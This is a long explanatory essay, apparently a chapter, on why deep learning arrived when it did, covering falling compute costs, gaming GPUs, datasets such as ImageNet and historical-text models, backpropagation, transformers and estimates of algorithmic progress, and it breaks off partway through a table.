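By 2006 the cost had fallen by a factor of about seven trillion. Almost none of that drop happened before the Second World War, when the best machines were only ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. The much older abacus was still competitive. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion took an average of 75 seconds to add fifty numbers, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator took 120.

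The trend changed around 1944, though the exact year is uncertain. By Nordhaus's figures, the cost of computation then halved about every two years until 1980 and about every thirteen months after that. He warns that estimates for the early machines differ by as much as a factor of three, but that error is small compared with a fall by a factor of trillions. He also checked his index by running a very long series of additions and multiplications on a personal computer, and the result was within about 15% of what the index predicted. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the cost has continued to fall rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

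These figures explain why nobody could have trained the 2012 network in 1950, but not why it had to wait until 2012, since a machine that could have done the job existed from the early 1990s. Nordhaus reports that the fastest supercomputer of June 1993 did 59.7 billion FLOP/s. Running at full speed throughout, it would have finished the training in three months. At full speed, the fastest of November 2006 would have needed 28 minutes.

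Hardly anyone could afford a supercomputer, however. In 2002 IBM's Blue Horizon, with a top speed of 1,700 billion FLOP/s, had a list price of $50 million. By 2010 a graphics card made for games had nearly the same top speed and sold for about $500. This comparison somewhat overstates the card's relative speed, because engineers rate supercomputers on more precise arithmetic, but neural networks do not need the extra precision. Price matters a great deal in research because people rarely get a network right on the first attempt. A team with its own $500 card can run one experiment after another, rather than the single attempt it might get by booking three months on the world's fastest computer.

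### What games had to do with it

A video game has to calculate the colour of a million or more dots on the screen dozens of times a second. The calculation is much the same for every dot, and most dots do not depend on one another, so a chip can work on many at once. An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores, the parts that carry out instructions, and is good at long chains of varied steps. A GPU has hundreds or thousands of simpler cores that all do the same thing to different numbers.

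Neural networks happen to involve the same kind of work. For each picture, the 30 inner units of the digit network require 23,520 multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. Processing 100 pictures together takes more than 2 million multiplications, and the chip can fetch each weight from memory once and use it for the whole batch. Mathematicians call this operation matrix multiplication, and Hwang notes that training and running a network consist largely of many identical operations of this type. Only the layers have to run in order, because each one uses the output of the layer before.

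In 2004 Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung ran a neural network on a GPU and made it nearly twenty times faster, according to *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (Dean, 2022). Programmers had to disguise their calculations as graphics until 2007, when Nvidia, the largest maker of GPUs, released software that let them write ordinary programs for its chips. In 2009 Rajat Raina and colleagues published speed-ups of up to 72.6 times over the best version for an ordinary processor, and a gain of that size can turn several weeks of training into a day. The largest speed-up was for one type of network that learns from examples that aren't labeled with right answers, and another method they tried gained much less.

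Dean, who was a head of research at Google when he wrote this account, had expected something similar much earlier. In 1990 he wrote an undergraduate thesis on training a network with many processors at once, convinced that 64 of them would be enough to tackle interesting problems. He now thinks that the computers of 1990 were about a million times too weak, and that computers became powerful enough in about 2008. This roughly matches Nordhaus's figures. If the cost of computing kept halving every thirteen months from 1990, the same money would have bought about 100,000 times as much computing by 2008, and a GPU could supply the remaining factor of ten.

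Video game players, not AI researchers, paid for this hardware. Designing a new chip and preparing a factory to make it costs so much that a company must sell a huge number of copies to recover the money. In the 1990s and 2000s the buyers were mainly people who wanted better-looking games and replaced their cards every few years. Neural network research was too small and unfashionable a field to support such a product. Babbage had needed a government to fund a machine with one customer, whereas the 2012 network ran on two purchased cards whose development millions of players had already funded.

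Once networks became commercially useful, companies designed chips specifically for them. Dean explains that training usually works well with 16-bit numbers and that a trained network can often run on 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, whereas scientific programs often need 32 or 64 bits. Circuits for shorter numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. Google's first chip of this kind, the Tensor Processing Unit, ran trained networks 10 to 100 times faster than the ordinary processors and GPUs of its day.

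### Training compute since 2012

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every twenty months until around 2010, roughly as fast as chips improved. Since then it has doubled about every six months. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is a billion times as much as the 2012 network took, or a roughly fivefold increase each year for thirteen years. If the same pace continued, the largest training runs of mid-2026 would have used between 2 and 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but developers now rarely publish these figures, so nobody outside the companies can check this extrapolation.

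Better chips account for only a small part of the increase. The H100, a data-centre chip Nvidia announced in 2022, has a top speed roughly 600 times that of the games card from 2012. The rest of the billionfold growth came almost entirely from using more chips for longer. The 2012 network needed two GPUs for less than a week, while xAI had a cluster of about 200,000 GPUs by the time it released Grok 4. No company would have spent billions of dollars on such a cluster in 2012, when the best evidence that larger networks would repay the cost was a program that labelled photographs.

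## Data: why there was nothing to train it on

Training the network that won the image contest in 2012 took only two graphics cards, but it also required about 1.2 million labeled photographs. Nobody had published a labeled collection of that size before 2009. Later language models needed hundreds of billions of words of digital text.

A program needs many examples because it has to handle cases that are not among them. Yuksel and Yilmazer (2025), in *Data-Driven Breakthroughs and Future Directions in AI Infrastructure*, illustrate this with handwritten digits on a grid of 28 by 28 dots. If every dot is either black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures, or about 10²³⁶, and the standard collection of such digits has 60,000. A program trained on a single upright 1 has useful weights only for the dots in that stroke, so it will probably fail when the next writer's 1 leans over or stands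 to one side. Training on pictures from many writers gives it useful weights across the rest of the grid. Researchers call the number of examples a method needs to reach a given accuracy its sample complexity.

Larger networks usually need more examples, because a network with many weights can fit a small collection by memorizing it. Builders of language models often aim for about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on old Polish texts, applies this rule to an earlier collection of about a million words and finds that it would support only about 100,000 weights. The rule describes the best use of a fixed amount of compute and is not a strict minimum. GPT-3, for example, was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight.

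Children need far fewer examples than AI programs do, but even they spend years looking and listening. Almost everything that children saw and heard through history went unrecorded, so no program can be trained on it. If the 250 million people alive two thousand years ago each spoke 10,000 words a day, together they would have spoken as many words as there are in GPT-3's training text in a little over two hours.

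Before a computer can learn from an experience, someone has to record it, turn the record into numbers and collect it with a great many others. To train a program to name objects, someone must also label each picture with the right answer, much as a parent points at a dog and says "dog". Text needs no labels if the task is to predict the next word, because the next word in the text is the right answer.

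### From papyrus to the web

For most of history, people recorded very little, and much of the effort went into copying it by hand. Little survives even from ancient Greece, one of the best-documented ancient cultures. The Thesaurus Linguae Graecae, a digital library of Greek literature, holds 105 million words, most of them from the Byzantine Middle Ages, according to *How much writing from ancient Greece is preserved?* (2015). *How much Greek survives from the classical period?* (2008) sorts an earlier edition by date and counts 20.2 million words up to AD 300, leaving out the roughly 10% of the collection that has no firm date.

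The table compares these figures with the training text of GPT-3 and of Qwen3, a model Alibaba released in 2025. In the table, a token equals three quarters of a word, which is about right for English but only a rough guide for Qwen3, whose training text covers 119 languages.

| Text | Words | Multiple of the Greek up to AD 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving Greek up to AD 300 | 20 million | 1 |
| All Greek in the digital library | 105 million | 5 |
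| GPT-3 (300 billion tokens) | 225 billion | 11,000 |
| Qwen3 (36 trillion tokens) | 27 trillion | 1.3 million |

At the Polish paper's rate, 20 million words would support a model of about two million weights, and GPT-3 has nearly 90,000 times as many. Including lost works would make little difference. Even if ancient authors wrote a hundred times as much Greek as has survived, the total would be less than 1% of GPT-3's training text. A papyrologist quoted in languagehat's *AI Model for Ancient Papyri* (2026) says there are also about a million unread papyri. If each contained 100 words, they would add 100 million words.

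Printing made copies cheap from the 1450s, and over time it gave far more people a reason to write. In 2010 Google's engineers estimated that the world had about 130 million different books. At 80,000 words each, that would be some ten trillion words. Nearly all of them were on paper, and getting them into a computer was slow. The Brown Corpus of 1964, an early collection of digital English, contained one million words. *Classical Greek in the Open Greek and Latin Project* (2026) describes forty years of work on a collection of about 41 million Greek words, some of which typists entered twice so that editors could catch errors.

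The web, which opened to the public in 1991, removed most of this labour. People typed their words straight into computers, and a program could gather the pages by following links. Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, reports in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* that by 2005 Google had collected more than 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text for its translation software. That is six times as many tokens as GPT-3 was trained on fifteen years later.

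Researchers outside such companies could use Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. It made up about 80% of the text OpenAI assembled for GPT-3, but closer to 60% of what the model was trained on, because OpenAI drew on cleaner sources more often. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* gives the 80% figure as Common Crawl's share of the training tokens.

### Could a language model have learned from old books?

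Several groups have recently trained models only on text from before a chosen date, which partly tests whether enough text existed before computers did. They train new models because existing ones are bad at playing a person from the past. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that up to 20% of the answers from modern models contained disclaimers, such as saying they were not familiar with something "as of 1914". Its own model, GPT-1914, trained on books from 1880 to 1914, avoided later ideas but was too small to write fluently.

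Later models are larger. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TimeCapsule*, trained one with 1.2 billion weights on texts from 1800 to 1875. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, gathered 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, mostly from the nineteenth century, and trained TypewriterLM on about two and a half passes through them. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained talkie on 260 billion tokens from before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court cases. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) also describes a Classical Chinese model with a cut-off of 1840.

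Luo and colleagues gave several of these models two multiple-choice tests, one on school science and the other on choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. A model that guessed would score about 25% on either. For comparison, they also tested GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, and a small version of Qwen3.

| Model | Date of text | Weights | Science | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
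| TimeCapsule | 1800 to 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30% | 26% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700 to 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 36% |
| talkie | before 1931 | 13 billion | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-2 XL | up to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% | 49% |
| Qwen3, small version | up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 66% |

Text from before 1931 was enough for talkie to match a 2019 model on these tests, though talkie needed eight times as many weights. The modern wording of the tests accounts for part of the difference. When Luo and colleagues rewrote suitable everyday scenes in an early nineteenth-century style, TypewriterLM rose from 36% to 40% and GPT-2 XL fell from 48% to 41%.

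For a cleaner comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie, with the same design and compute, on text from the web. The twin did better on average, but the two were similar at basic language and arithmetic, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap in factual knowledge. Poor scanning probably explains some of the rest. In separate experiments, models trained on ordinary machine-scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on text that people had transcribed. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

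They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In September 2026, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed talkie among the largest models of its kind. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, talkie scored about 20% on knowledge questions, compared with 98% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had far more training of every kind.

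Even so, nobody could have built talkie in 1930. Although the text was on paper, about 40,000 typists working at 40 words a minute could have entered all of it in a year, which a rich government could have afforded. But training talkie took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, some 40,000 times as much as the 2012 network, and nobody in 1930 had an electronic computer, a network design or a training method.

The models also show some influence from after their period. Talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 because its training text accidentally included later documents. Luo and colleagues traced their own model's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a journal that began before 1913 and kept publishing. Such leaks seem to be rare, since no model in Luo and colleagues' tests correctly dated and described more than about 0.1% of events after its cut-off. Levine and colleagues introduced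 a larger modern influence when they used Claude, a present-day model, to grade talkie's answers while teaching it to hold a conversation.

These experiments are therefore good evidence about the amount of text. By 1930 there was enough text in English alone to train a modest language model, but the ancient Greek text that survives would have been far too little.

### How Fei-Fei Li's team built ImageNet

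Photographs were plentiful long before they were useful for training. For more than a century people kept them as prints and negatives, which a computer could not read until somebody scanned them. Digital cameras, and then phones with cameras, produced digital files, which people put on the web. By the end of 2011, Facebook's users were uploading more than 250 million photographs a day.

Very few of these pictures had reliable labels saying what was in them. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who moved to Princeton University in January 2007, set out to supply them. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* draws on her memoir for this account. As a student she had built a collection of 9,000 images in 101 categories, checking them herself over a few months, and had noticed that programs did better when they had more varied examples. She had also read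 an estimate that the average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object, and wanted to build a collection on that scale.

Li took the categories from WordNet, a database of 140,000 English words. She removed the verbs, the adjectives and the nouns for things nobody can photograph, such as "truth", and kept about 22,000 kinds of object. Her team typed these names into Google's image search to find candidate pictures, and a person then had to check whether each one showed the object. Li planned to hire Princeton students for this, but she and her graduate student Jia Deng worked out that the checking would take more than 18 years.

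Amazon had recently opened Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for small payments. Using it cut the time to two years. Three people checked each of the 14 million pictures in the final collection, for a total of at least 42 million checks, or nearly 58,000 a day.

Many colleagues thought the project was a mistake. In 2007, one mentor told Li, "I think you've taken this idea way too far." They had doubts about the labour, and few people expected the programs of the time to gain much from so many pictures. When the team published ImageNet in 2009, the conference organisers gave it a place in a poster session instead of a talk.

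To attract interest, Li started an annual contest with a smaller set of 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories. For two years the doubters seemed right. The 2010 winner, a support vector machine, was only slightly better than existing work, and the 2011 winner barely improved on that. Li began to wonder whether she had been wrong, but a neural network won the third contest in 2012.

A team in 1990 could hardly have built ImageNet because, even with more students to speed up the checking, it could not have searched the web for millions of digital photographs. But the pictures alone were not enough, since researchers who trained support vector machines on them in 2010 and 2011 made little progress.

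### Did datasets set the pace?

In his essay for Edge, Wissner-Gross suggested that a lack of data might have been the main thing holding AI back. He took six well-known advances and looked up how old each one's central method and dataset were at the time.

| Advance | Age of the method | Age of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue wins at chess, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
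| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 years | under a year |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet names objects in photographs, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

On average, the advances came about 18 years after the method was introduced but less than three years after the dataset became available. If researchers had been waiting for ideas, we would expect the advances to have come soon after the methods.

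Six cases that one person picked are a small sample, and two of them fit badly. Deep Blue had a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games but relied mainly on the speed of its search. The Atari "dataset" is software that runs old video games, so the learning program produced its own examples by playing them. Without these two cases, the average age of the methods is still 18 years, and that of the datasets falls to two years.

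The way Wissner-Gross dates methods and datasets is a bigger problem. He dates a method from its earliest form, even when the program used a much later variant, but he dates Watson's documents from their latest update, even though Wikipedia, one of the sources, was already ten years old. Researchers also replace their datasets often, so the one behind any advance will usually be recent, whatever caused the delay. They often replace their computers too, so a third column for the age of the hardware, which Wissner-Gross does not include, would probably also show short gaps.

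He also wrote in 2016 that existing methods and hardware might be enough for machines to pass human examinations within a few years, given the right data. Language models later passed many examinations, but they used the transformer, which appeared in 2017, and far more compute than anyone was using when he wrote.

Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, a 2025 essay by the researcher Jack Morris, makes a similar case from four breakthroughs. Deep networks succeeded when they could learn from ImageNet, and transformers when they could learn from the text of the web. Chatbots improved by learning from people's ratings of their answers. The latest models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, learn from "verifiers", tools such as calculators and compilers that can check results. Morris argues that the methods behind all four existed by the 1990s. He adds that researchers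 spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network and got it to perform about as well as a transformer on the same data. This suggests to him that the data limits what any method can learn.

That result is evidence that the transformer has good substitutes, but not that a network from the 1990s would have done as well. The substitute also took a year of work on method. Most of Morris's data sources were available well before the breakthroughs. Google had more than a trillion tokens of web text in 2005, compilers date from the 1950s, and a company could have paid people to rate answers at any time. Something else had to change before these sources became useful. For example, a model cannot learn much from a compiler until it writes programs that sometimes work. Of the four sources, only ImageNet was a new collection that appeared shortly before the corresponding advance.

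Yuksel and Yilmazer also conclude that access to data was the main catalyst, and they offer a rule of thumb:

AI capability ≈ number of samples × data efficiency

If learning depends on the amount of data multiplied by data efficiency (how much a method learns from each example), doubling either factor has the same effect, so the rule gives no reason to put data first. Word2Vec, a 2013 program, learned the meanings of words from the words that appear near them. Its inventor, Tomas Mikolov, deliberately simplified his network so that it could process more text. This change of method let him use text that already existed.

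### Programs that make their own examples

In some fields a computer can produce the data itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo trained first on human experts' games and then played millions more against itself. Its successor AlphaZero, announced in 2017, used no human games. It started with the rules and random moves, and after each game it adjusted its weights to favour the moves that had led to a win. In nine hours it played 44 million games of chess against itself, more than sixty times as many as Deep Blue's collection contained, and became stronger than the best chess programs of the day.

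Chess has had nearly its present rules for about five hundred years, and AlphaZero learned it from those rules by playing against itself. A shortage of recorded games therefore cannot explain why AlphaZero did not come earlier. It used 5,000 of Google's Tensor Processing Units to generate its training games. For chess, enough compute and a suitable method made up for having no recorded games.

A program can learn chess from scratch because the rules determine exactly which moves are legal and who has won. Learning this way is harder when useful feedback is rare. According to *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II could not learn from scratch and first had to imitate 971,000 games between people, or about eighteen years of continuous play at ten minutes a game. In conversation, no rules determine whether a reply is sensible or a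 joke is funny, so a program that began with random words would have no way to detect when it was improving. Developers can check mathematics and programming automatically, but they apply these checks to models that have already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

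## Method: what had to be discovered

AlphaZero's programmers had the rules of chess and 5,000 processors, but they also needed a procedure for using a lost game to improve the network's weights. Every trained network depends on such a procedure, which people had to work out from older mathematics.

The rule that trained the program to tell a 0 from a 1 is a small example of a method built on earlier discoveries. After each picture, the program added 0.1 × (y − p) × x to each weight. Here p is the probability the program gives to the digit being a 1, so the right answer has probability p when the digit is a 1 and 1 − p when it is a 0. Training should raise the right answer's probability. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat began to make the idea of probability precise in 1654, in letters about gambling. Calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed later in the seventeenth century,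 gives the rate at which one quantity changes as another does. As a weight rises, the logarithm of the right answer's probability changes at a rate of (y − p) × x, so the rule moves each weight a small step in the direction that raises that probability. Augustin-Louis Cauchy described this method of improving a result by small steps in 1847.

In 1936 Alan Turing defined an algorithm exactly, as anything a simple machine can do by reading and writing one symbol at a time on a tape. He also proved that a single machine can carry out every algorithm if someone writes a description of it on the tape, so one computer can run any learning program. Turing's definition was less essential than calculus, because Babbage had designed a programmable machine a century earlier and anyone can apply the training rule with a pencil. Deriving the rule, though, requires probability and calculus, so nobody in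 the Bronze Age could have done it, even with unlimited means of calculating by hand.

### Backpropagation on two weights

A single unit cannot learn some simple tasks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of such units. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) gives the usual example, "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a unit multiplies the inputs by weights u and v, adds the results, and outputs 1 when the sum is above a threshold θ. When both inputs are 0, the output must be 0, so θ cannot be negative. Either input alone must give 1, so u and v are both greater than θ. But then u + v is also greater than θ, and the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

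A network with an inner layer can compute "exclusive or", but the training data include the right answer only for the final unit, not for the inner units. Backpropagation solves this problem with the chain rule of calculus. For example, if B changes twice as fast as A, and C changes three times as fast as B, then C changes six times as fast as A.

The smallest network that needs it has two weights. The input x reaches an inner unit through the weight w₁, and the inner unit's output h reaches the final unit through w₂. Both units use the formula from the digit program, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ):

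h = σ(w₁ × x)

p = σ(w₂ × h)

Suppose that x is 1, w₁ is 1, w₂ is −1 and the right answer y is 1.

1. Run the network forwards. The inner unit gives h = σ(1) = 0.731, and the final unit gives p = σ(−0.731) = 0.325.
2. Find the error at the end, y − p = 0.675.
3. Change w₂ by the old rule, with h as its input. The change is 0.1 × 0.675 × 0.731 = 0.049, so w₂ becomes −0.951.
4. Carry the error back to the inner unit. Multiply it by the old value of w₂ and by the slope of σ at the inner unit, which is h × (1 − h) = 0.197. The result is 0.675 × (−1) × 0.197 = −0.133.
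5. Change w₁ by the same rule, using this new error signal. The change is 0.1 × (−0.133) × 1 = −0.013, so w₁ becomes 0.987.

Running the network again gives p = 0.333, slightly closer to 1. The first weight had to fall because the inner unit acts on the final one through a negative weight, so a smaller h produces a larger p. In a deeper network, the program repeats step 4 for each layer.

One could also find the changes by nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network. The digit network with 30 inner units has 23,550 weights, so this would take 23,550 extra runs for every picture. Backpropagation finds all the changes in one backward pass. According to *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), working out the slopes takes about as much computation as one forward run.

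### Why people kept rediscovering it

Engineers working on control problems, such as steering a rocket, were using much the same calculation by the early 1960s. Henry Kelley published a version in 1960 and Arthur Bryson another in 1961. Their systems passed through many stages, and they wanted to know how a small change at an early stage would affect the final result.

Seppo Linnainmaa described the efficient general method, with working computer code, in his 1970 master's thesis in Helsinki. He was studying how rounding errors build up in a long calculation and did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos formalized the method in his 1974 Harvard thesis, which included some preliminary discussion of networks. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Werbos published the first application of the method to neural networks in 1981. David Parker and Yann LeCun each developed their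 own versions in 1985.

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in 1986. Their experiments showed that a network's inner units came to represent useful features nobody had specified. They trained one network on facts about two family trees, and some of its inner units came to stand for a person's generation or branch of the family. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes a 2018 interview in which Hinton says that many people had found the method before him and that his group's contribution was to show what it could learn.

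Most of these people did not know of one another. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) recounts that Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after making the discovery themselves, and that few people appreciated Werbos's thesis until Parker came across it. The thesis *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) says that Werbos had studied Linnainmaa's method closely, but neither of the other two histories reports such a link.

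One obstacle was that McCulloch and Pitts had given their units a sudden threshold, and many later researchers did the same. The slope of such a unit is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so the chain rule multiplies every error signal by zero. Someone had to replace the jump with a smooth curve, although mathematicians had known a suitable one since the 1830s.

### Why deep networks were hard to train

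Backpropagation works in principle for any number of layers, but at first adding layers brought no improvement in practice, according to *Data-Driven and Theory-Guided Pseudo-Spectral Seismic Imaging Using Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2025). Much of the trouble comes from step 4, which multiplies the error signal by a weight and by the slope of σ. That slope is h × (1 − h), which is never more than 0.25, so if no weight is greater than 1 in size, each layer passes on at most a quarter of the signal.

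| Layers the signal has passed back through | Largest share left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/16 |
| 5 | about 1/1,000 |
| 10 | less than 1/1,000,000 |

With ten layers, the earliest weights hardly change from their random starting values, and the later layers depend on their output. Larger weights can make the signal grow instead. With weights of 8 and a slope of 0.25, it doubles at each layer and reaches about a thousand times its original size after ten. The table follows a single path, but in a wide network many paths meet at each unit, and their signals can add up or cancel. Sepp Hochreiter analysed the shrinking signal in his 1991 thesis in Munich, and Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues published a similar analysis in 1994.

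Researchers also had reasons not to try very hard to train networks with many layers. In 1989 several mathematicians proved that a network with one inner layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units. The proofs don't guarantee that training will find the right weights, but they made extra layers look unnecessary. Leech and colleagues add that many researchers expected training to get stuck at poor solutions and misapplied statistical theory to conclude that large networks would inevitably memorize their examples.

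Part of the solution was a different formula for the units, the rectifier, which outputs s when s is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 for every active unit, so the signal passes back at full strength. Kunihiko Fukushima used rectifiers in 1969, but they became popular only after several groups tested them between 2009 and 2011. AlexNet, which won the image contest in 2012, used them. Its designers reported that a small test network learned about six times as fast with rectifiers as with an older S-shaped formula.

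Better starting weights also helped. If each unit adds up 100 inputs, each multiplied by a random weight with a typical size of 0.05, the terms partly cancel and the total is typically √100 × 0.05 = 0.5 times the size of one input. Ten layers then shrink the signal about a thousandfold, even before the units apply their formula. Weights with a typical size of 1/√100 = 0.1 keep the signal steady. Xavier Glorot and Bengio published a rule of this kind in 2010, and Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft adapted it to rectifiers in 2015. Rectifiers need weights about 1.4 times as large because they turn roughly half of the totals into 0.

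He's team also showed in 2015 that better starting weights were not enough for very deep networks. A plain network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20, even on the pictures used to train it. They added skip connections, which carry the input of a block of layers around the block and add it to the output:

output = x + f(x)

The slope of the output is now 1 plus the slope of f. Even if the slope of f is close to zero, the total is close to 1, so the error signal can still pass back through the layers. The team used these connections to train a network of 152 layers, which won that year's image contest. Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues in Switzerland had published a similar design seven months earlier.

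Batch normalization, also from 2015, rescales the totals inside the network during training to keep them in a moderate range. A network trained this way needed one fourteenth of the computation to match the accuracy of an existing image network.

The methods that had to be discovered take surprisingly little information to describe. Leech and colleagues cite a calculation by Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang, who wrote out everything needed, beyond the best practice of 2011, to train an image network with 95% accuracy. Their description came to 1,032 bits, about as much as a sentence of 130 letters. AlexNet, the breakthrough of 2012, had only eight layers and used neither skip connections nor batch normalization, so the lack of those two techniques cannot explain why the breakthrough did not come sooner.

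### What the transformer changed

Before 2017, most programs for translation and other language tasks used recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. After each word, the network updates a list of numbers that summarises everything so far, and it needs that list to process the next word. A passage of 1,000 words therefore takes 1,000 steps in order, however many processors the computer has. The error signal also has to travel back through every step, and it tends to shrink on the way. In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber reduced the shrinking with a design called the LSTM, which carries information forward by addition, much as a skip connection does, but still has to process the words in order.

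In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added a mechanism called attention, which let a translation network draw on any word of the original sentence as it translated. Three years later Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer, which removed the recurrent part and kept attention as the only link between words.

For each word, a transformer calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To score how relevant one word is to another, it multiplies the query of the second by the key of the first, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

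share of a word = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the words

In the sentence "The dog chased the cat because it was angry", suppose "dog" scores 3 and "cat" scores 1 for the word "it", ignoring the other words. Since e³ is 20.1 and e¹ is 2.7, "dog" gets a share of 88% and "cat" gets 12%. The network mixes their values in those proportions to form its new description of "it". Training sets the weights that produce the queries, keys and values.

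A 1,000-word passage has a million pairs of words to score, and no score depends on another. The whole calculation is a set of matrix multiplications, which a GPU does well. Any two words are also one step apart, so the error signal does not have to pass through the words in between. But doubling the length of the passage quadruples the number of scores.

This advantage applies mainly to training, when the computer already has the whole text and can practise predicting every word at once, with the later words hidden. A trained model still has to write new text one word at a time. A transformer would have been much less appealing on a 1990 processor, which did one operation after another.

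Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that by 2017 the transformer could match a leading 2014 translation network with 61 times less training compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows as training runs get larger.

### Simultaneous invention

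Several of these ideas occurred to different people at nearly the same time, which is common in the history of science. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus. They argued that once a culture has the necessary parts, someone will probably combine them. For instance, after people had boats and steam engines, a steamboat was bound to follow. Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961 and suggested that multiple discovery is the normal pattern. He thought many discoveries seem to have a single author only because rivals heard the news and stopped work.

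Such clusters are evidence that discoveries have prerequisites. If two people were each equally likely to find an idea in any year of a thousand, they would find it within ten years of each other only about 2% of the time. When discoveries repeatedly fall this close together, something each idea needed had probably become available shortly before.

However, the lists exaggerate the effect. Nobody can independently discover something that everyone already knows, so all independent discoveries of an idea must happen before news of the first one spreads. The number of scientists has also grown enormously, so discoveries of every kind are concentrated in recent times. The psychologist Dean Simonton showed in 1979 that the numbers of discoveries made independently by two, three or more people are roughly what chance would produce if many people tried and each seldom succeeded.

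A list of multiple discoveries also leaves out the centuries when people had everything they needed but nobody had the idea. Paper, cloth and fire were ancient when the Montgolfier brothers sent up their balloon in 1783. Similarly, a programmer in the 1950s could have written the rectifier in one line.

Backpropagation relies on the chain rule, which Leibniz was already using in the 1670s. It came nearly three hundred years later because hardly anyone before computers had a reason to find the slopes of a calculation with thousands of steps. Kelley and Bryson had such a reason because they were working out how to steer rockets, and Linnainmaa had one because he was studying rounding errors in computer calculations.

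The late arrival of ideas like the rectifier probably accounts for some of the wait after 1945.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers measure progress in method separately from progress in machines by fixing a result and tracking how much compute each new method needs to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, both then at OpenAI, used the 2012 score of AlexNet, whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test pictures. By 2019 a network called EfficientNet needed 44 times less compute to match that score, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, the traditional rate of improvement in chips would have cut the cost of compute by a factor of 11.

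Most of the gain came from learning faster. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the pictures and half as much arithmetic per pass. If AlexNet's designers had stopped training after 62 passes instead of 90, they would have lost almost no accuracy, and the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) used a statistical model of many image networks and found faster progress, with the computation required halving every nine months.

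Estimates for language models vary much more. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports, that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A later recalculation with updated data gave a far wider range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many tests on one scale and estimated that the compute needed fell sixfold each year.

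The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of the dangers of AI. For each of several levels of ability, the paper draws a line through the models that reached that level with record low compute. The average of the slopes, weighted by the writer's judgement, is 60× per year.

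Experiments give much lower numbers. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained small models with the network designs and text collections of different years. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, kept the data and model size fixed.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 times | none |
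| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Image recognition | 2.5 times | not shown |
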